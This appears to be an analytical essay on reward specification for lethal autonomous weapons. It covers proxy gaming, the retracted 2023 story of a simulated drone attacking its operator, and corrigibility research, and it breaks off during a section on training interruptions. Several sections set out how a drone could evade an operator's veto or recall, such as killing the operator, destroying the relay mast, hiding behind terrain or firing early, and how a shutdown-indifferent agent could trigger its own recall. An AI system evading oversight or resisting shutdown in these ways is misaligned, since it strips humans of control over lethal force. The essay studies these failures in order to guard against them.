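# Specifying objectives for lethal autonomous systems and the risk of proxy gaming

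## What an objective leaves out when it is written as a score

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses roughly this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The definition is broad enough to cover landmines, the rapid-fire guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears. These weapons may or may not use artificial intelligence, but they all need an objective, which is a statement of what they are to achieve in a form that a machine can act on.

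A machine can act only on what it can measure, and much of what a commander wants or the law requires cannot be measured. Designers therefore use a proxy metric, a quantity that stands in for the result they care about, such as targets struck, damage dealt, or a heat reading that matches a stored pattern. A retracted 2023 story about a simulated drone that attacked its operator made the dangers of such scores widely known, but armies had encountered them long before, in the body counts of the Vietnam War.

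### Learning from reward, and firing on conditions

A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, usually by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The reward function is the formula that produces those numbers. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy over many runs, usually in a simulator, so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

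What the training maximises is the return, the total reward over a whole run. With later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy π is its expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Because the return counts reward from the whole run, an agent can learn to give up reward now for more later. In Bista's example, a drone serving a communications network may have to leave a busy area to recharge. A program that learns to recognise cats gets pictures with the correct labels, but a reinforcement learning agent gets only the reward and is never shown the right move. Anything the reward formula omits has no influence on what the agent learns. Suppose the formula gives one point per radar destroyed and has no term for ambulances. If two policies destroy the same radars but one also hits an ambulance, both get the same return, so training does not favour either.

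A rule-based weapon engages when its sensor readings meet conditions that its designers wrote, and it does not learn. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for the British campaign group Article 36, divides this process into three parts: sensors produce data about the surroundings, an analysis step compares the data with the conditions, and a match triggers force. The conditions make up the target profile. According to the ICRC, a profile may consist of a vehicle type's shape, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction. For a simple mine, it can be little more than a weight.

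The designers of both kinds of system have to do the same translation, but their mistakes have different effects. An error in a target profile doesn't change, so the weapon makes the same mistake whenever the same readings recur. When the error is in a reward function, the agent learns from it, and better training makes the agent's behaviour reflect the error more thoroughly.

### What a commander means by "neutralise the air defences"

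A human unit would easily understand a commander's order to neutralise the enemy's air defences before friendly aircraft cross the front at dawn. Those defences consist of radars that find aircraft, launchers that fire missiles at them, command posts that link the two, and the crews who operate them.

An order to neutralise air-defence radars can succeed without destroying any of them. It succeeds if the crews switch their radars off for fear of missiles that home in on radar emissions, and keep them off until the aircraft have passed. Air forces call this suppression. The order also succeeds if a crew surrenders, and firing on that crew afterwards would be unlawful. The commander also expects the unit to keep some missiles for the next day, spare the bridge that friendly troops will need next week, and not black out a hospital to cut the power to one radar. The order leaves all of this out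 because any trained officer already knows it.

The value of a single strike also depends on the rest of the operation. The ICRC discusses nearly this case, in which loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger operation against an air-defence system, and accepts that the user may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Destroying a radar that covers the flight path is worth a great deal at five in the morning and perhaps nothing at noon, but a count of destroyed radars goes up by one either way.

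Other scores are somewhat better but still flawed. "Radars no longer transmitting" counts suppressed radars, but it also counts radars whose crews have switched them off to set an ambush. "Own aircraft lost" is closer to the purpose, but the surest way to keep it at zero is to fly no aircraft, and losses are known too late to guide the attack.

### Legal rules that depend on context

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, adds requirements that no order may set aside. Many of them are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Protocol I), in force since December 1978. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances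 at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. They may not attack anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), which covers the wounded, the sick and those who are surrendering.

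The ICRC holds that these assessments cannot easily be reduced to a formula, and it gives several examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps protection from attack if the aim is to sell them, but loses it for as long as the act lasts if the aim is to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same theft in either case. A soldier who puts down a rifle to raise both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it. France and Belgium are among the states that read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) likewise notes that detecting a firearm does not settle the legal status of the person holding it.

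The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when. On the ICRC's reading, the user must therefore judge at activation whether every strike that could follow, anywhere in the weapon's area of operation and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. In that sense, a target profile is a legal judgement made in advance that stays fixed while the facts change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and goes back to carrying civilians before the strike arrives.

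Part of the argument rests on the limits of current sensors, and better sensors could weaken that part. They would not resolve whether harm is "excessive", which no instrument can measure. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty, and its case is strongest where weapons target people. It concedes that tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by nature, carry a much lower risk because their status changes little and they seldom resemble civilian objects. An air-defence radar is therefore close to the easiest target to judge under the law, but an order to neutralise air defences still loses most of its meaning when it is reduced to a count.

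Governments disagree more about what the rules imply than about the rules themselves. After a workshop on the subject, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reported wide agreement that people may rely on autonomous functions, within limits, when applying the rules. One reason participants gave for the limits was that some rules require decisions in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group on these weapons, repeats that their use must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. In November 2026, opposition from states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group received two more years to draft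 an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Russia contends that existing law already governs the technology, and most participating governments replied that its drafters did not have automated targeting in mind, but neither position gives programmers a numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm.

### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking or proxy gaming, means scoring well on an objective as written while defeating its purpose. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two overlapping sources. The reward itself may be flawed, or the reward may be reasonable but the environment may contain a glitch or omission that lets the agent skip the task.

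A well-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent had not malfunctioned, because the researchers had trained it to score points.

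Designers often can't replace the score with the real goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game, winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and returning to the surface, which happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from. Designers instead use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for useful steps, or the game's own score, which awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the upper levels and killed monsters there indefinitely. Winning a battle is also rare and distant, so anyone who trains a combat agent will be tempted to reward intermediate steps too.

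Dharna and colleagues treat the NetHack result as an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law applies regardless of motive, and the NetHack agents had no notion that anyone disapproved. The measure can also fail suddenly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while. The true reward then collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a developer who checked the agent before the collapse would have found nothing wrong.

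### A formal test, and a worked example

Skalse and colleagues gave this idea its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true objective. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A score and the true objective it stands for form a hackable pair if changing from one policy to another can improve the score while making the real result worse. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. Hackability does not imply that any particular agent will make the change.

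In the air defence example, suppose that the aircraft need a corridor open for six hours and the proxy is "maximise targets struck". Assume that the true objective is worth 10 points per hour of open corridor, minus 1 per munition (one for each strike) and minus 30 for each strike on a protected person or object. Three policies are available. *Suppress* hits the two radars that cover the corridor, and the other crews switch off their systems. *Sweep* hits every working radar and launcher it can find. *Harvest* hits whatever is quickest to hit: a few working systems far from the corridor, then decoys and abandoned equipment, and then three legally protected targets, one of them a crew that has surrendered.

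| Policy | Targets struck (proxy) | Working air defences among them | Protected people or objects among them | Hours open | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 60 − 2 = 58 |
| Sweep | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 60 − 7 = 53 |
| Harvest | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 − 12 − 90 = −82 |

The proxy ranks the policies in the reverse of their true order. Harvest has the highest proxy score and the worst result. It would still come last, with 8 points, if the penalty for protected targets were removed, so its position does not depend on the value someone assigned to a life. Any such value is a fiction, because the law does not let an attacker offset an unlawful strike with extra hours of open sky. A flat prohibition is closer to the legal rule, although safeguards of this kind have their own difficulties.

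One repair is to count only working air defences. Sweep then scores highest with 7, followed by Harvest with 4 and Suppress with 2. The proxy is still hackable, because it ranks Harvest above Suppress, but an agent that found the best score would now choose Sweep and lose only five points of true value. A hackable proxy need not lead to disaster. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe enough under limited optimisation.

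Counting hours of open corridor does better still. That score ties Suppress with Sweep, puts Harvest last and does not reverse the true order of any pair, so it is unhackable across these three policies. Suppose a fourth policy, *Flatten*, keeps the corridor open for all six hours by bombarding everything beneath it, using 20 munitions and making five strikes on protected targets. Its true value is 60 − 20 − 150 = −110, the worst of all, yet the score ranks it level with Suppress and above Harvest. Widening the range of available behaviour has made the same proxy unsafe.

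For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable. The paper's main theorem shows that no such proxy exists over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, because two reward functions can be unhackable there only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. The proof is short for agents that can remember an initial coin toss. A weighted coin decides at the start whether the agent follows a policy that is best on both measures or one that is worst on both. For any given policy, some weight makes this mixture score the same as that policy on the proxy, and some weight makes it score the same on the true objective. If the two weights differ, a coin weighted between them beats the given policy on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, the weights must therefore be equal for every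 policy, which means that both measures rank the policies identically. The result also holds for agents that respond only to the present state, but the proof is longer.

For weapons, the theorem means that checking a score against the tactics its designers thought of gives weak evidence about how an agent will behave if it searches beyond those tactics.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The formal test establishes that two rankings disagree. It does not identify the cause, and in war the cause decides the remedy.

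Some proxies are wrong from the start, even if nothing optimises for them. The ICRC describes a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could trigger it just as easily. The remedy is a better target profile, or limiting the weapon to fewer kinds of target and fewer places.

Other proxies work until an agent exploits them. With human crews, the number of radars put out of action might track real success quite well. But in a simulator where damaged radars return to service after an hour, an agent could learn to damage the same radars lightly again and again, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept returning to its three targets. In such cases, the people in charge have to change the reward, repair the simulator or limit what the agent can do.

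A third kind of failure comes from the people who report the figures. If a squadron's supplies or its officers' promotions depend on confirmed strikes, they tend to report doubtful strikes as confirmed. The weapon may have worked exactly as its makers intended. Retraining it would not help, but having the reports checked by someone who gains nothing from the total would.

Finally, an enemy has a strong incentive to manipulate the score. Dummy launchers and false radar signals can draw expensive missiles onto worthless targets that still add to the count. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A target profile that passed every test on a range may fail once an opponent has worked out what triggers it, and more testing against the old decoys will not reveal that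 weakness.

One of these failures can also lead to another. An enemy sets out decoys, an agent rewarded per strike learns that decoys are the easiest targets to hit, and staff under pressure for results record them as launchers. Harvest's twelve strikes could reach headquarters this way, and headquarters could not tell from the total alone which part of the chain to fix.

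## The 2023 story of a simulated drone that attacked its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air and space combat at its London headquarters. One of the nearly 70 speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long report by two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, covers his talk in a short passage near the end. The passage's heading, "AI – is Skynet here already?", refers to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

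According to Robinson and Bridgewater, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred result. At times the operator vetoed a strike on a site that the drone had correctly identified, but, in Hamilton's words, "it got its points by killing that threat". So the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from its objective. Hamilton said the trainers then trained the drone with a points penalty for killing the operator, and it began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

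Hamilton meant the story as a warning. He had been cautioning the audience against relying too much on AI, which he thought was easy to deceive, and he concluded that nobody should discuss AI or autonomy without discussing ethics.

### The correction of 2 June

On 2 June the society added a note to its page saying that Hamilton had told it he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. It had "never run that experiment", he said, but would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* carried both the note and a denial from Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, that the service had conducted any such simulation.

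The two explanations do not quite match. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Stefanek also said the comments were "taken out of context" and "meant to be anecdotal", which blames the people who repeated the story rather than Hamilton, who said he "mis-spoke". The published quotations fit Hamilton's explanation better, since Robinson and Bridgewater quote him as saying "We were training it in simulation", an odd way to introduce a hypothetical.

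*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checker Full Fact, could not establish where outside the military the thought experiment came from, or verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners may have run. The War Zone questioned whether press officers at headquarters would even know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton commanded a test group. This raises a reasonable doubt about how much the denial covers, but it is not evidence that a test took place, and the only person who had described one withdrew the description.

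DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled ...* (2023) reports that when the outlet asked to interview Hamilton, the Air Force replied only that it had quickly clarified his statement. He kept his post and later spoke about AI elsewhere. In a later interview, Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast, summarised his view that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, because AI is software that follows narrow rules and guardrails set by people. The emphasis is very different from that of his remarks in London, but the two positions are compatible, because the drone in his story attacks people as a result of following a narrow rule that they set. Hamilton has since retired from the Air Force and now hosts The Fighter Pilot Podcast.

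### How the story outlived its correction

The uncorrected story circulated for about a day before the correction. On 1 June, The Guardian (2023) reported "a virtual test staged by the US military" as fact. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (98.7 The River, 2023), published on an American radio station's website, did the same. It credited a Twitter user who had taken the story from the society's summary, so its readers were three steps removed from the talk.

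People kept retelling the story after the society posted its note. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed ...*, traced an Instagram video, posted on the day of the correction, that presented the events as real. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false three days later. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* mentioned the denial but kept the original claim in its headline. It also attributed the drone's behaviour to "several simulations", although Hamilton had described only one. Spyscape's *WarGPT*, an article about military language models, repeated the anecdote after a disclaimer.

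Suspicious readers could also doubt the denial. Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator* set out two rival accounts. Either the Air Force was blurring the facts about something that had happened, or Hamilton had adapted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the retraction came too late for people who already distrusted the military's use of AI. They went from believing that the simulated attack had happened to believing that it could have. Shanahan thinks they are wrong about the second claim too, but Hamilton's correction supports it. This raises the question of what conditions in a simulation would produce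 the outcome Hamilton described.

### What the simulation would have needed

A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. To train a drone against missile sites, they need terrain, the sites, and a model of how the drone flies and shoots, but they don't need a body for the operator. The simplest way to represent a human decision is a "go" or "no-go" signal produced by a few lines of code, which the agent cannot bomb. For the drone to kill its operator, someone has to put the operator on the map as an object that weapons can destroy, allow the drone to aim at its own side, and make the no-go messages stop once that object is gone. Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* reassured readers that the operator and the tower were imaginary even in Hamilton's account. Because they were imaginary, somebody would have had to program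 both into the simulation.

Even if the operator is on the map and within range, the agent gains from attacking the operator only under certain rules about what a veto does and which kills earn points.

| Rule in the simulator | What the agent gains by killing the operator |
|---|---|
| A no-go has no effect, and every kill scores | Nothing, because it can ignore the order |
| The weapon stays locked until a "go" arrives | Nothing, because no further "go" can arrive |
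| A no-go locks the weapon, silence leaves it free, and every kill scores | Points for each site the operator would have spared |
| The weapon always fires, but a kill after a no-go costs points and a kill after silence scores | Points for those sites, without the penalty |
| Only kills that the operator has approved score | Nothing, and it forfeits the points for sites the operator would have approved |

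Attacking the operator raises the drone's score only if the simulator lets the drone fire when it receives no order. Hamilton's account is ambiguous on this point. An operator who says "yes, kill that threat" seems to be authorizing a strike, and a drone that needs this authorization can never score again after killing the operator. The War Zone noticed the difficulty and asked whether the system could rewrite its own parameters, since it was supposed to need human input before a strike. It would not have to if it were free to fire whenever no order arrived.

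The scoring rule was a separate design choice. Hamilton's remark about how the drone scored implies that it earned points for destroying a site whether or not the operator had approved the strike. A designer could have added one condition to the reward function so that only approved strikes earned points, which would have removed the incentive for the attack.

The agent also has to discover during training that attacking the operator raises its score. An agent that learns by trial and error cannot learn the value of an action it has never tried, and shooting the operator earns no points immediately. The points come later in the run, from strikes the operator would otherwise have vetoed. Training can credit the shot for those points, but only if the agent has taken that shot in runs where the operator would have vetoed a strike.

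How often that happens depends on the layout. Suppose an untrained agent picks its first target at random from twenty objects on the map, one of which is the operator's station. In 10,000 practice runs, it will attack the station first about 500 times, which is often enough to learn from. If the station is instead far behind the drone's starting point, reaching it might take thirty successive choices to keep flying away from the missile sites. If an untrained agent has a 50% chance of making each choice, it will reach the station in about one in a billion runs, and in practice would never discover that the station matters. Hints in the reward or a better method of exploration would improve the odds. A system that plans ahead could find the route without having tried it, if its model of the world included the link between the station and the vetoes.

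The second half of the story requires the same conditions to hold for the tower. The tower must be on the map, within reach and destructible, and the orders must pass through it with no backup channel. The trainers must also have responded to the operator's killing by deducting points for that act alone. Such a penalty discourages one way of silencing the operator but leaves the reward for silence in place, so further training favours whichever remaining way loses the fewest points. The drone would have gained nothing by bombing the tower if the trainers had penalised any loss of contact heavily enough, or had programmed it to fly home when contact failed. The War Zone asked why the system merely lost points for attacking friendly forces when a geofence, a boundary that the drone's weapons could not cross, might have ruled such attacks out.

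### Whether the outcome is plausible

The story provides no evidence about any real system. People who cite it as a finding about armed drones are citing a colonel's opinion, because there is no agent whose training anyone can examine and no figure for how many runs ended in an attack.

Shanahan goes further and says the events could not have happened as Hamilton described them. He points to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and says its review process "would have caught anything like this". The review process may be a good reason to doubt that such a drone would reach service, but it has little bearing on whether an agent would behave this way in a simulator, where Hamilton set the story and where a developer would want the flaw to appear. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop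 her first thought was that this is why the military tests in simulation.

Hamilton's claim that the scenario is plausible holds up better than his anecdote. If the drone is free to fire when it hears nothing from the operator, earns points for every kill, can easily reach the operator's station and trains for long enough, reinforcement learning would ordinarily produce an attack on the operator. The agent does not need to understand what an operator is, so Hamilton's description of a system that "started realising" things is misleading. Paul Scharre, who helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems and now works at the Center for a New American Security, made this objection when he told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in such agents has more to do with "taking the directions literally or finding hacks in their reward system" than with turning on a controller. His example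 was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last block fell so that it would never lose.

The society's note, however, described the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes", and the argument from logic doesn't show that the outcome is likely. Whoever invents a cautionary tale can choose every setting that leads to the ending, so the likelihood depends on how often engineers would choose the same settings unintentionally. Two of them are easy to choose by accident. A count of destroyed sites is the simplest score to program, and a drone that carries on when it receives no signal is obviously attractive where an enemy jams radio links.

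A simulator built only to train one drone seems less likely to include an operator who can be shot at than a large wargame, where weapons can usually hit both sides' bases and radio masts. Robinson and Bridgewater report that, at the same London conference, Jason Jones of the games company Matrix Games described Gamebreaker, a US defence research project that paired AI with a commercial wargame and ran it through thousands if not millions of iterations. Nothing in their account suggests that an agent attacked its own side. But a team that added a human veto to such a game and kept the game's own scoring could recreate most of Hamilton's conditions without noticing.

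Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department taking safety seriously before even running a simulation, and that it should increase confidence in the department's ability to field AI safely. Thinking through failures in advance is useful and takes little effort. But by Hamilton's account the idea came from outside the military, and it reached the public because an officer presented it as a test that had taken place. The episode provides little evidence of whether the people who write reward functions for combat agents check what happens when the operator goes silent.

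## When a mission score rewards escaping a veto or recall

Suppose a drone finds 20 targets on a mission, and its reward function gives 10 points for each one it destroys. An operator reviews them all and vetoes six (30 per cent). If the drone obeys, it destroys the other 14 and earns 140 points. If it escapes the veto, it destroys all 20 and earns 200 points, minus any points it loses by escaping. Escaping therefore gives a higher score whenever the drone loses fewer than 60 points by doing so. This assumes that the drone can fire without an order and earns points for unapproved kills, as in Tucker Hamilton's story of the drone that attacked its operator.

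Escaping the veto is worth at most the number of targets, times the points per target, times the share of strikes the operator vetoes. The incentive is therefore strongest where people most need the veto. If the operator stops 5 per cent of strikes, the system can gain at most 10 points by escaping, which may be less than it loses for the fuel a detour uses. If the system often picks bad targets and the operator stops 60 per cent of strikes, it can gain up to 120 points.

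A recall cancels the rest of the mission, so it can matter more than a veto. Suppose the drone has hit five of its 14 approved targets when it is recalled. If it obeys, it gives up the other nine, worth 90 points, which is more than it loses from all six vetoes.

### Why a penalty leaves other routes open

The trainers could deduct 100 points for attacking the operator. The attack would then earn 100 points, less than the 140 for obeying. Other ways to escape a veto or recall would remain, and the figures given here for them are invented.

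| What the drone does | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 0 | 140 |
| Attacks the operator and takes the penalty | 100 | 100 |
| Destroys the radio mast, using up the time for two strikes | 20 | 180 |
| Flies behind a ridge that blocks the signal | 10 | 190 |
| Fires before the operator has time to answer | 0 | 200 |

Each further penalty removes only one more row. The trainers have to think of every route in advance, because a single missed route is enough to defeat the veto.

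A penalty for any loss of contact would apply to both the mast and the ridge cases. But it would also penalize the drone whenever an enemy jams the link, and it would not discourage early firing, which leaves the link intact.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. They argue that penalizing unwanted behavior doesn't remove the incentive behind it. An agent penalized for deceiving its programmers, for example, still has a reason to deceive them, so it gains by finding methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They prefer a design in which the incentive never arises.

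Rewarding only approved strikes comes closer to that. But the drone can still earn the 60 points if it can get the operator to approve all 20 targets. If the drone chooses which image to send or how to label it, training would favour the images and labels that win approval. The operator would still make every decision, but the scoring would have influenced which evidence they saw.

### The Off-Switch Game

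A veto can also be useful to the agent if it carries information about which strikes are worth making. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with two players, a robot and a human, who share one payoff, the value U of the robot's action to the human. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

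Write p(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a strike is worth +10 if the target is a launcher, which has probability 0.9, and −40 if it is an ambulance, which has probability 0.1. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows a strike on the launcher and blocks a strike on the ambulance, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

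An agent that is certain every kill is good gains nothing by waiting for human approval. Striking at once is worth 10 points, and so is waiting if the human always agrees. If the human vetoes 30 per cent of the strikes, waiting is worth only 7 points on average. Over 20 targets, waiting earns 140 points and striking at once earns 200, as in the veto calculation. When a score gives 10 points per kill and no penalty for a bad kill, every veto counts as a human mistake.

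Real mistakes shrink the gain for an uncertain agent too. If the human makes the wrong call in a share e of cases, whether the target is a launcher or an ambulance, waiting is worth

9(1 − e) − 4e = 9 − 13e.

With one error in ten, that comes to 7.7. At 30 per cent it is 5.1, and beyond about 31 per cent the agent does better by striking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that errors become rarer as more is at stake, which may be too optimistic for an operator watching blurred video at the end of a shift. Their example of a human whom the machine should overrule is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, since it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

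A designer could apply this without building an agent that is uncertain about its own objective. The designer would only need to write the −40 into the reward function and train the agent in a simulator where it cannot always tell an ambulance from a launcher but the simulated operator can. Waiting would then earn more reward than striking, so training would favour it. But someone has to supply both the −40 and an operator who knows the truth, and a plain count of kills includes neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that an agent produces less value when it is more uncertain than the facts warrant. They add that if the agent has another way to learn what the human wants, it may do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

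The assumption that the human knows everything relevant fits poorly when a drone's camera is over the target but the operator has the list of protected sites. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each side sees something the other does not. In their example, a human knows whether a computer runs an old or a new operating system, and an assistant knows which of the two a piece of code suits. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system and loses 5 points, while old code on the new system loses only 1. An assistant that always asks before running code earns an average of 1 point, because the human has to decide without knowing which type of code it is. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

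The best assistant for this human sometimes bypasses the off switch. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less often. A better video feed for the operator might therefore improve results without making the drone submit more strikes for approval.

### Paying the agent to accept a stop

Another approach is to compensate the agent for what a veto or recall takes away. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat doesn't deter the AI if it can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

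For the drone, that would mean 10 points for every veto it obeys. Obeying would then earn 200, and no escape could earn more. At 5 points per veto, obeying would earn only 170, so any escape that loses fewer than 30 points would still score higher. At 15 points, obeying would earn 230, and the drone could earn even more by proposing ambulances to collect vetoes. Soares and colleagues prove the same pair of results for a shutdown button. The agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the reward for shutting down is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large.

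Their version of utility indifference sets the amount automatically. Let U_N be the value of the ordinary mission, U_S a function that rewards shutting down, and a whatever the agent does before anyone might press the button. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where
f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The correction f(a) makes the expected total the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent would not give up any mission value to change the odds of a press. After a press, no action can change f(a), and the agent does best by shutting down.

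Soares and colleagues also explain why this fails. Suppose the mission scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own button on tails, it expects 10. The button now stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the agent gets that same score when the button is pressed. A drone built this way would gain by arranging its own recall whenever a mission went badly. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage when things go badly, so that people press the button.

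The other flaw is that the agent has no reason to make the machines it builds or controls respond to a recall. Before the button is pressed, it acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, so a working recall system has no value to the agent. A drone that releases smaller munitions would not give up even one point of its score to make sure that they respond to a recall as well.

Later papers have tried to repair or replace the scheme. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, constructs a safety layer that counteracts the incentive to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward formula can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of environments. It instead ranks separate objectives, with safety ahead of the task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows that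 one such fix, training agents to have no preference between short and long runs, makes them give up rewards that only a longer run would bring.

All these schemes need a definition of shutting down, which is hard to give for a weapon in the air. An office program can save its files and stop, but a munition that switches off its motor falls on whatever is below, and one that circles until its fuel runs out still has a live warhead when it comes down. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, argues that a stop works only if the surroundings can handle the move to a safe state. The payoff of 0 for switching off in the Off-Switch Game assumes that such a state exists.

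### Interruptions during training

Interruptions can distort what an agent learns even when its reward function is correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and bring it inside. Trying to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor work more important. In the same way, a drone whose operator often recalls it from the edge of a town could learn to avoid that area, or to approach it where the signal is weak.

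Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's actions, and keep it out of the description of the world that the agent learns from. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q of how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and update it after every step. Where r is the reward just received, s′ the new situation and a′ an action there, they move the estimate towards

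Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action that actually comes next.

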